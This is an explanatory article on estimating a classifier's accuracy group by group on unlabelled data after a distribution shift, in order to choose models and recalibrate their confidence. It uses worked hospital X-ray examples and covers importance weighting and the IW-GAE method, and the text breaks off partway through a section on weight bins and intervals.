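# Estimating accuracy group by group on unlabelled data to choose models and correct their confidence after a distribution shift

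## The problem: a model meets new data without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays with pneumonia and those without it. Its developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs with the right answer recorded, and test it on other labelled examples from the same place. When another hospital starts to use the classifier, the X-rays there may differ from those in training, and usually nobody has labelled them. Researchers call this change in the inputs distribution shift. One way to cope is group accuracy estimation, which splits the new inputs into groups, estimates how often the classifier is right in each group, and uses the estimates to choose between classifiers and correct their reported confidence.

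Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, studied a typical case. A hospital wants software that detects pneumonia and can choose from six ready-made models, five built for medical images and one, CLIP, for images in general. The available labelled X-rays come from elsewhere, in three public collections of 37,457, 4,770 and 563 images. The researchers used PadChest, a collection of 88,018 X-rays from a different institution, to stand in for the hospital's own data. PadChest has labels, which they needed to check their answers, but a real hospital would have to pay radiologists to label its X-rays.

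The labelled X-rays from elsewhere are the source data, and the hospital's own unlabelled X-rays are the target data. The two may differ in scanner, imaging protocol or patients (*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, 2026). The hospital has to pick one of the six models, which is the decision Larrea and colleagues studied. It also has to decide how far to trust each prediction, so that only doubtful X-rays need to go to a radiologist.

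### Confidence and calibration

For each input, a classifier produces one raw score per class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017).

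The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by their confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 but are right 80 percent of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 60 percent of the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE of 4 to 10 points, and a 110-layer image classifier reached 16.5. Computing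 $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ requires labels, so a hospital without them cannot compute the model's ECE on its own data.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property. Developers fit the temperature on labelled validation data. This reduced the ECE of that 110-layer classifier from 16.5 points to 1.3. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation data and the later data come from the same distribution, which a hospital that takes over somebody else's model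 cannot assume.

### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. A hospital with younger patients sees a different mix of X-rays, but any particular X-ray is as likely to indicate pneumonia there as at a hospital with older patients.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the inputs within a class stay the same. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University and 27 of 103 at Emory University. The sites probably differed by more than label shift, because Emory's patients were also younger. Under pure label shift, malignant masses would look alike at both sites, and so would benign masses.

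Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, two hospitals might define pneumonia differently, so the same image counts as a case at one but not at the other.

Much of the work on covariate shift relies on the importance weight, $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which is how much more common an input is in the target data than in the source data. If one sort of X-ray makes up 10 percent of the source data and 40 percent of the target data, its weight is 4. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels commonly assume that the only change is covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no method can work for every kind of shift, so each method has to assume something about the shift.

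### Why a source test score misleads

In an invented example, model A reads X-rays of patients standing, sitting or lying in bed. Each position defines a group, and the model's group accuracy is the share of its predictions within that group that are correct. The new hospital has many more bedridden patients than the hospital that supplied the source data.

| Patient's position | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B | Share of source data | Share of target data |
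|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.95 | 0.88 | 60% | 30% |
| Sitting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 30% | 30% |
| Lying in bed | 0.50 | 0.70 | 10% | 40% |

On the source data, model A's accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.86. On the target data, it is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.725. Overall accuracy falls by 13.5 points even though accuracy on each group of patients (standing, sitting and bedridden) is unchanged.

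The source score can also rank two models in the wrong order. Model B is slightly less accurate than model A on standing patients and much more accurate on bedridden ones. Its accuracy on the source data is 0.838, lower than model A's, so anyone choosing by source score would take model A. On the target data, model B's accuracy is 0.784, almost six points higher than model A's.

Calibration suffers in the same way. Suppose model A reports a confidence of 0.95 for standing patients, 0.85 for sitting patients and 0.80 for those in bed. It is badly overconfident only for patients in bed. Because they make up just 10 percent of the source data, the ECE on that data is 4.5 points. The ECE rises to 13.5 points on the target data, where patients in bed are more common.

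A large source test set can be a decent guide to which model is best after a shift, at least for the six models and one task that Larrea and colleagues tested. They gave each model a small extra classifier trained on source labels, then ranked the models by AUC on held-out source images. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. With 7,506 held-out images from the largest collection, the source ranking exactly matched the true order on PadChest. With 954 images from the middle-sized collection, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.83. When they cut the test images from the largest collection to 50, it averaged about 0.6. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how accurate the best model will be at the new hospital, or which of its predictions to doubt.

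### When the group accuracies change too

The table shows the easy case, where each group's accuracy is the same in both places. This assumption can fail in two ways.

One reason a group's accuracy can change is that the mix of images inside it changes. Suppose half of the source X-rays of sitting patients are sharp and half are blurred, and model A gets 90 percent of the sharp ones and 70 percent of the blurred ones right. Its accuracy on the group is then 80 percent. If three quarters of the group's images are blurred at the new hospital, its accuracy there is 75 percent. This is still covariate shift, and reweighting the labelled source data can correct for it. With a weight of 0.5 on the sharp images and 1.5 on the blurred ones, the source data also give 75 percent. Splitting the group into sharp and blurred images would also have solved the problem, if somebody had recorded which images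 were blurred.

The other way is concept shift, and the source labels don't help with it. If the new hospital defines pneumonia differently, model A's accuracy on bedridden patients might be 0.40 there instead of 0.50. Its total accuracy would then fall from 0.725 to 0.685, but the unlabelled X-rays would look the same as under the old definition. More X-rays without labels would not reveal the difference either, a point that *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes for unlabelled data in general.

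Real transfers can involve both. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, studied a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital after discharge. When they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which served a different population, accuracy fell by 6.1 percent on average. In one subgroup, containing 41.8 percent of the new patients, it fell by 15.4 percent. Their tests pointed to both covariate shift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and in each case to the number of emergency department visits. The two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the number, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The diagnosis depended on knowing the outcomes at both hospitals. With unlabelled data from the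 second hospital, the researchers could have seen that the visit counts looked different, but not how this affected accuracy.

The risk of concept shift depends partly on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs are the more common problem with images, because people label images fairly consistently. In tabular data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes because important variables are missing from the table. In an example from Singh and colleagues that uses census data, a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance lost 13.7 percent of its accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4 percent in a subgroup that covered half the people there. They found the subgroup with their test for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

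Medical images can have this problem too, however. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for tissue slides, includes 20 transfers between hospitals that share one definition of the labels. Fitting a temperature on source data, the standard repair, made the target ECE worse in 16 percent of cases on these transfers. It made the ECE worse in 61 percent of cases on the benchmark's original pairs of datasets, where the meaning of the labels also differed.

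### One set of estimates for two decisions

Good estimates of the group accuracies on the target data, obtained without target labels, would help the hospital make both of its decisions.

To choose a model, the hospital averages each model's estimated accuracies across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the target data. This gives 0.725 for model A and 0.784 for model B, so the hospital chooses model B. The shares are easy to get because counting how many patients were lying in bed requires no diagnosis.

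Each prediction's confidence can be set to the estimated accuracy of the group that the input belongs to. If the hospital had kept model A, an X-ray of a bedridden patient would then get a confidence of 0.50 instead of 0.80, and a sensible rule would send it to a radiologist. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because with two classes only an infinite temperature would lower 0.80 to 0.50, and it would also lower the justified 0.95 for standing patients to 0.50.

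The second use, correcting confidence, requires the estimate for each group to be accurate. Suppose the estimate for standing patients is 8 points too low and the one for bedridden patients is 6 points too high. Over the target data the errors cancel exactly (0.30 × 8 = 0.40 × 6), so model A's overall score is right while the confidence is wrong for 70 percent of the patients. If the confidences are nearly right, however, the overall score must be nearly right too, because Joo and Klabjan (2024) show in *IW-GAE* that the error in the average is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error of the confidences.

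They also split that squared error into two parts. One comes from misestimating a group's accuracy. The other comes from giving a single number to inputs that differ in difficulty, and it remains even when every group accuracy is right. For example, a sharp image of one sitting patient and a blurred image of another both get 0.80, which is too low for the sharp image and too high for the blurred one.

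### Where the idea came from

Choosing models and correcting their confidence were each studied before the two were combined. Mattei and Loureiro recount that in 1958 the statistician David Cox used what is now called temperature scaling to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. In 2001 Zadrozny and Elkan proposed histogram binning. In the two-class case, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the method sorts predictions into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of positive cases in its bin. This is very close to using a group's accuracy as confidence, but it requires labels from the population where the model will be used.

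In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (2007), Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller introduced the idea of correcting a test score for a shift. Ordinary validation averages a model's errors over source examples. They multiplied each error by the importance weight of its input, and proved that the weighted average is almost unbiased under covariate shift if the weights are known. In a toy problem where the new inputs lay mostly in a region with few training examples, ordinary cross-validation picked models with an average test error of 0.356, while the weighted version achieved 0.077, close to the best possible 0.069. By 2020 other researchers were also using importance weights to fit temperatures.

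Joo and Klabjan combined the two lines of research in work first released in 2023 and presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. They sort predictions into ten groups by confidence, estimate each group's accuracy on the target data with importance weights, and use these ten estimates for both calibration and model selection. They assume covariate shift without concept shift. Their setting is unsupervised domain adaptation, in which developers train a model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data so that it does well on the target. Choosing a model is harder in this setting because one project can easily produce hundreds of candidates.

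That choice was still an open problem in 2026. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 such models for eleven medical transfers and tried 13 methods of picking one without target labels. They compared the picks with those of an oracle, which can see the target labels. Even with the best method for each transfer, which can't be identified without labels, the chosen model was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the oracle's. The 13 methods did not include Joo and Klabjan's group estimates.

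## Choosing the groups

In the example of models A and B, the groups came from the patient's position, a recorded attribute like the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age. A hospital could also group its X-rays by the model's confidence, as Joo and Klabjan do, or by the class the model predicts. None of these groupings requires labels. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) calls any such rule a grouping function, and the rules range from coarse to so fine that every input has its own group.

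Every prediction in a group gets the same accuracy estimate, so ideally they should all be about equally likely to be right. The groups should also show whether the model does badly on some part of the population, but these two aims often conflict.

### Groups of similar confidence

Grouping predictions by confidence suits the first aim. Even when a model is overconfident throughout, its predictions at 0.9 confidence are usually right more often than those at 0.6, so a narrow range of confidence tends to contain predictions of similar accuracy.

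Sorting by confidence can fail at the second aim, because it can mix populations that have the same confidence but different accuracy. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), among respondents with some college education, a model's average confidence was 0.561 for Asian and other respondents and 0.560 for Black respondents. The model was right for 54.4 percent of the Asian and other respondents but only 48.2 percent of the Black respondents. Across all the groups of ethnicity and education, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points.

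Calibration doesn't rule this out. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people, 60 percent of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, yet it might be that everybody in one half of the set has cancer and only 20 percent of the other half do. They call the resulting error the grouping loss.

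To look for grouping loss in real models, the researchers used the internal features of 15 image classifiers to split the predictions in each confidence bin into two regions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most of the networks had clearly different accuracies in the two regions. There was little or no difference on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet, the kind of data the models were trained on. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had a grouping loss on topics it had not seen in training, but none on those it had. So confidence groups seem to be least uniform after a shift, which is when the hospital needs them. Recalibration did not help, because it changes the confidence assigned to a group of predictions but keeps the same predictions together.

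### Groups by attribute and by predicted class

Grouping data by a recorded attribute can reveal failures that don't show up in the model's confidence. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026) trained a model on slides from Munich to tell from a small preview image whether a tissue sample was frozen or preserved in formalin and paraffin.

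| Source of the slides | Scanner maker | Test slides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Leica | 480 | 0.89 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | Leica | 8,800 | 0.81 |
| Augsburg | Philips | 695 | 0.56 |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH | 202 | 0.50 |

Half of the Regensburg slides were frozen samples, so random guessing would have been as accurate there. This problem isn't visible in the accuracy over all the slides, which works out at about 79 percent. Thaeter and colleagues, however, had labels from all four places. If a hospital groups its images by scanner and none of the source data come from its own scanner, that group has no labelled examples to estimate from.

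Attribute groups also mix easy and hard cases, such as the sharp and blurred images of sitting patients. Even the best possible model is usually more accurate on one population than on another when their cases differ, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. And somebody has to think of the right attribute and record it. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write in *MCGrad* that practitioners often struggle to specify subgroups by hand.

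Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested how much recorded attributes miss. They used a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, with images from a collection that has more than 80 recorded attributes. Its accuracy was 88 percent for men and 87 percent for women, and it ranged from 80 to 94 percent across all 17 attribute groups. The two extremes were patients with fluid in the lungs and patients with a collapsed lung, but a hospital with unlabelled images would not have those diagnoses. Without groups based on a finding in the image, the range is 81 to 91 percent.

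The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to form 15 groups from the model's predictions and from image features computed by a second network. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Part of this spread comes from the share of patients with enlarged hearts, which varied from 8 to 61 percent between groups. The records did not explain some of the differences. For example, two groups with similar recorded attributes differed in accuracy by 6 points.

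The worst of the 15 groups consisted mostly of images in which the model predicted an enlarged heart. This suggests that the predicted class, which is easy to record, might already separate the good predictions from the bad. The overall results support this. Bissoto and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.87, a sensitivity of 0.47 (the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected) and a specificity of 0.94 (the share of normal hearts that it classified correctly). These figures imply that the model was right roughly 58 percent of the time when it predicted an enlarged heart and 91 percent of the time when it did not. That gap is about as wide as the one between the best and worst of the 15 groups.

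Grouping by predicted class matters most when one class is rare, because models then tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for calibrating each class separately. With two classes, though, this grouping yields only two groups, and each can still contain very different patients, as *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out.

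A hospital can combine the rules, for example by sorting the X-rays of bedridden patients by confidence. Combining rules makes the groups smaller. Ten levels of confidence, three positions and two predicted classes make 60 groups, many of which will contain few labelled source images.

### When pooling predictions helps

Why use groups at all, instead of estimating the accuracy of each prediction separately? Joo and Klabjan answer with a condition under which pooling gives a smaller error. Let $\beta(x)$ be the chance that the model's prediction for input $x$ is right. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because two patients with practically identical X-rays may have different diagnoses. Suppose a group contains $N$ inputs with one label each. The estimate from a single label is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The pooled estimate gives every input the share of correct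 predictions in the group. Pooling has the smaller expected squared error if

$$\frac14\Bigl(\max_x \beta(x)-\min_x \beta(x)\Bigr)^2\;\le\;\frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar\sigma^2$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average of $\beta(x)(1-\beta(x))$ over the group.

The right side measures noise. A single label is correct on average, but it can only be 0 or 1, so its expected squared error is $\beta(x)(1-\beta(x))$. Pooling divides this noise by $N$ but ignores real differences between the inputs, which adds the variance of $\beta$ within the group. That variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, which gives the left side.

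For 100 inputs with accuracies between 0.7 and 0.9, the left side is 0.2² / 4 = 0.01. On the right, $\beta(1-\beta)$ is smallest at 0.9, where it equals 0.09, so the right side is at least 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.089. The left side is much smaller, so pooling is more accurate. If the accuracies are spread evenly over the range, the pooled estimate is typically off by about 7 points for an individual input, and the estimate from one label by about 40 points.

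The condition can fail in the cancer example. If the classifier predicts cancer for everyone with a risk of 0.6, its accuracy is 1.0 in one half of the set and 0.2 in the other. The left side is then 0.8² / 4 = 0.16, while the average noise is 0.08 because labels in the first half have no noise. In this case, a single label per person would be the better guide.

The condition is easy to meet mainly because the proposition compares pooling with estimating a prediction's accuracy from one label, a weak method that nobody would normally use. It does not compare pooling with the model's own confidence, which practitioners would use instead. In the example with accuracies from 0.7 to 0.9, a confidence that is off by 5 points for every input has a squared error of 0.0025. Even a perfectly known group accuracy has a larger error, about 0.0033, because it gives the same number to inputs with different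 accuracies. If the confidence is 20 points too high, its squared error is 0.04 and the group accuracy is far better. So pooling helps when a model is badly miscalibrated, as models often are after a shift, and it can do harm when the confidence was nearly right. The proposition also assumes labels from the group in question, whereas the hospital has none for its own X-rays. It gives a reason to form groups, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate their accuracy on target data.

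### Sorting source and target predictions together

To estimate a group's accuracy on the target data, Joo and Klabjan need labelled source predictions in the same group. They therefore sort both kinds of prediction in one list:

1. Compute the confidence of every source prediction in the usual way.
2. Compute the confidence of every target prediction after dividing its raw scores by a temperature $t$.
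3. Pool the two sets, order them by confidence and cut the list into ten equal parts.

The temperature adjusts for the fact that overall confidence can differ between the two settings. If the model is more confident on the new hospital's X-rays without being more accurate, a target prediction at 0.9 should be grouped with source predictions at a lower confidence. A temperature above 1 moves the target predictions down the list, and one below 1 moves them up.

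Joo and Klabjan try six temperatures from 0.85 to 1.10 and use their reweighting method to pick one. The range is narrow, so the confidence of 0.88 in the earlier example, with raw scores of 2 and 0, can only move between 0.86 and 0.91. But the temperature only helps decide which group a prediction joins. The confidence users finally see is the group's estimated accuracy, which can be much lower.

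The ten groups have the same total number of predictions, but the mix of source and target predictions can differ. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target predictions, each group has 200 members, but one might have 180 from the source and 20 from the target. In some of Joo and Klabjan's experiments, a group contained no target predictions. This does no harm, because the group's estimate isn't used for any target prediction. A group with many target predictions and few source predictions is more of a problem, because a few labels then determine the confidence assigned to many target predictions.

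They also tested a different grouping rule on OfficeHome, a collection of around 15,000 pictures of everyday objects in 65 categories, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. On four randomly chosen transfers between these styles, they replaced the confidence groups with groups of images that had similar importance weights, so the images in each group were about equally typical of the target data. The table gives the resulting ECE on the target, in percentage points.

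| Transfer | Groups by importance weight | Groups by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Art to product | 14.18 | 4.70 |
| Product to clip art | 34.67 | 17.49 |
| Real-world to clip art | 35.08 | 9.52 |
| Real-world to product | 5.30 | 8.14 |
| Average | 22.31 | 9.97 |

Joo and Klabjan attribute the difference to the mix of accuracies inside each group. An image typical of the target data can be easy or hard to classify, so a group of images with similar weights contains both kinds. The weight groups did better only in the transfer from real-world photographs to product pictures, by almost 3 points. Four transfers with one training method are not much evidence, and the experiment did not include groups by predicted class or by a recorded attribute. Still, it suggests that the choice of groups can matter a lot even when the rest of the method stays the same.

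### How many groups

If there are too few groups, each covers a wide range of confidence, and very different predictions get the same accuracy estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that merging confidence levels into wider bins can only add to the spread of true probabilities within a bin. If there are too many, each has few labelled source predictions, so its measured accuracy is mostly noise.

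The table shows the size of both effects in an invented example. A two-class model has 2,000 labelled source predictions, with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and each prediction's chance of being right equals its confidence. The errors are typical values, in percentage points, when every prediction gets the measured accuracy of its group.

| Number of groups | Error from differences within groups | Error from noise | Both together |
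|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 27 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The total error changes little over a broad middle range of numbers of groups. Joo and Klabjan found something similar when they varied the number of groups from 4 to 27 on the same four OfficeHome transfers. In most cases the average ECE changed by no more than about 10 percent, although with only 4 groups the results varied a lot between transfers. They recommend 10 to 20 groups, the range other researchers commonly use for binning predictions.

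The best number of groups depends on how many labelled source examples there are. With 200 labelled predictions instead of 2,000, the noise in the invented case would be about three times as large, and 4 groups would work better than 10. Adding groups also cannot correct the kind of error that Perez-Lebel and colleagues studied. If the predictions for two patients have the same confidence but different chances of being correct, they stay in the same group however finely the hospital divides the confidence scale.

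### Comparing models with different groups

When the groups come from a model's own confidence, each candidate model groups the X-rays differently. An image in model A's most confident group may be in a middle group for model B. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes the same effect in weather forecasts. Two calibrated forecasters can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and 30 percent without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

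Comparing such models group by group can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose two new candidates, C and D, each have a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group.

| | Model C: share of target data | Model C: accuracy | Model D: share of target data | Model D: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 80% | 0.90 | 40% | 0.95 |
| Low confidence | 20% | 0.60 | 60% | 0.65 |
| All X-rays | 100% | 0.84 | 100% | 0.77 |

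Model D is more accurate in both groups, yet model C is 7 points more accurate overall, because far more of model C's predictions fall in the high-confidence group. Only the averages over all target X-rays in this table allow a fair comparison. Accuracies within groups based on predicted class can't be compared fairly either, since two models can predict different classes for the same image. If the groups are based on recorded attributes, the hospital can also compare models within a group, because a bedridden patient is in the same group whichever model is used.

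## Estimating group accuracy by reweighting source data

The hospital can check predictions only on the source X-rays, because only those have labels. Importance weighting uses these labels to estimate accuracy on the hospital's own X-rays. It gives a source prediction more weight if similar images are more common in the target data than in the source data, and less if they are rarer.

Suppose a group contains 100 labelled source predictions on two kinds of image, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, this group holds all the data, so it is equally common before and after the shift.

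| Kind of image | Source predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Share of source | Share of target | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 20% | 60% | 3 |

The model got 82 of the 100 source predictions right, so its source accuracy is 0.82. Weighting the correct predictions gives an estimated target accuracy of (72 × 0.5 + 10 × 3) / 100 = 0.66. This matches the true target accuracy, 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66.

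In general, let $c(x)$ be 1 if the prediction for input $x$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r$ be the group's share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. The accuracy of group $G$ on the target data is then

$$\alpha_T(G)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[w(X)\,c(X)\mid G\bigr]$$

Dividing by $r$ is necessary because a group that is twice as common in the target data as in the source data has an average weight of 2, which would otherwise double its estimated accuracy.

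The formula requires covariate shift without concept shift, and every kind of target input must also appear in the source data (*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, 2026). Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that if the second condition fails, the weighted average of a model's loss is always too low. This happens because the sum leaves out target data with no counterpart in the source.

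Accuracy has the same problem. Suppose the target images are 40 percent A, 40 percent B and 20 percent a third kind, C, that the source hospital never produced. The weighted correct predictions total 0.56 and the weighted errors total 0.24. The remaining 0.20 is C, so the true accuracy could be anything from 0.56 to 0.76, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

### Estimating the weights

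Nobody hands the hospital the true weights. The usual way to estimate them is to train a second classifier, often a logistic regression, to tell source images from target images. This requires no diagnoses, only the knowledge of which hospital each image came from. If $p(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from the target, and there are $N_S$ source and $N_T$ target images, the weight is

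$$\hat w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\cdot\frac{N_S}{N_T}$$

With 100 images from each hospital, 20 source images and 60 target images would be of kind B. A good classifier would give such an image a 60/80 = 0.75 probability of coming from the target, which gives the correct weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Joo and Klabjan fit the logistic regression to the features that the model computes from each image, 2,048 numbers per image in their main experiments. They copy images from the smaller dataset until both are the same size, which makes the second factor equal to 1. They also keep all weights between 1/6 and 6. Limiting the weights is common; for example, *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) replaces the highest 5 percent and lowest 5 percent of weights with the values at those cut-offs.

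Limits are necessary because the formula magnifies errors when $p(x)$ is close to 1. If the classifier's output is 0.01 too high, the weight rises from 1 to 1.04 when the correct output is 0.50, but from 49 to 99 when it is 0.98. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that even when all of a classifier's probabilities are nearly right, the weights can be far off where source data are scarce.

### Why the weights are poor in high dimensions

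An image consists of thousands of numbers, and small differences in many of them add up to a large difference between two hospitals' images. The classifier's weights are unreliable when the two sets of images are this easy to tell apart.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows this with an example in which each input is a single number. The target values follow a bell curve centred on 3 and the source values follow one centred on −3, both with standard deviation 1. The logarithm of the true weight is then $6x$. In a finite sample, the two sets of values may not overlap at all, so the logistic regression can separate them perfectly. It can then always improve its fit by making its slope steeper, so the slope goes to infinity instead of stopping at 6, and the resulting weights are useless.

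Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measured the distance between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio, and found that estimates became poor above about 20. At a divergence of 20, the ratio is typically in the hundreds of millions. In high dimensions the divergence can easily reach the hundreds. More data helps very little. In their simplest test, with only one parameter to fit, the fitted value was far from the best one even with 10,000 samples, and the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

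Part of the reason is that classifiers fit regions with very high weights badly. *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees* (2016), a particle physics paper, points out that these regions matter most for reweighting but least for telling the two datasets apart, because nearly everything in them belongs to one dataset. They therefore add little to the training loss.

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, derived an upper bound on the error of a classifier trained with estimated weights. The part of the bound that comes from the weights shrinks as $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}$, where $m$ is the number of samples, $p$ the number of dimensions and $\beta$ the smoothness of the weight function. With $\beta=2$, halving this part takes 16 times as much data in 4 dimensions and 4,096 times as much in 20.

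Even perfectly known weights can make the estimate less precise, because they reflect every difference between the hospitals, including those that have no effect on accuracy. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the example it is 100² / 200 = 50, so the 100 weighted predictions are about as informative as 50 unweighted ones. If half of the source images but 90 percent of the target images are bright, and brightness is unrelated to the diagnosis or the model's errors, the weights of bright images are multiplied by 1.8 and those of dark images by 0.2. The expected estimate is still 0.66, but the effective sample size falls to about 30.

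One remedy is to compute the weights from a few features instead of the whole image. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that this can raise the effective sample size and recommend it as good practice. But the features may leave out something that affects the labels, as Jiao and colleagues explain. If the features don't record whether an X-ray is blurred, a sharp and a blurred image can have the same features and get the same weight. The chance of a correct prediction for images with those features then differs between a hospital with many blurred images and one with few, so covariate shift in the full images becomes concept shift in the features.

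There are also better ways to estimate the weights. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two real ones, estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. Srivastava (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, trains one classifier to tell all the real and intermediate datasets apart. Joo and Klabjan's method, importance weighted group accuracy estimation (IW-GAE), instead uses logistic regression only to sort images by rough weight, then chooses the final weights by optimisation.

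### Bins and intervals

The method starts by replacing thousands of individual weights with ten:

1. Set aside part of the labelled source data and train the logistic regression on the rest, together with the target images.
2. Compute a rough weight for every target image and every source image that was set aside.
3. Sort all these images by rough weight and cut the list into ten bins of equal size.
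4. Count how many source and how many target images fall into each bin.

These bins contain images with similar rough weights, whereas the groups in the previous section contain predictions with similar confidence. One group therefore usually includes images from several bins.

A bin's weight is its share of the target images divided by its share of the source images. If a bin holds 20 percent of the source images and 60 percent of the target images, its weight is 3, whatever the logistic regression predicted. The counts can therefore correct a classifier that is overconfident but puts the images in roughly the right order. Joo and Klabjan took this step from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which re-estimates the weights by counting partly because the classifier has probably overfitted its training images.

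Shares estimated from a sample are uncertain, so the method computes an interval for each weight. The number of source images in a bin follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range that contains the true share with at least the stated probability at any sample size. The lower end of the weight's interval is the lowest plausible target share divided by the highest plausible source share, and the upper end is the highest plausible target share divided by the lowest plausible source share.

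The example also has 100 target images, 40 of kind A and 60 of kind B, and each kind is one bin. Ordinary 95 percent intervals give the following results.

| Bin | Source share | Target share | Weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1.7 to 5.5 | 3 |

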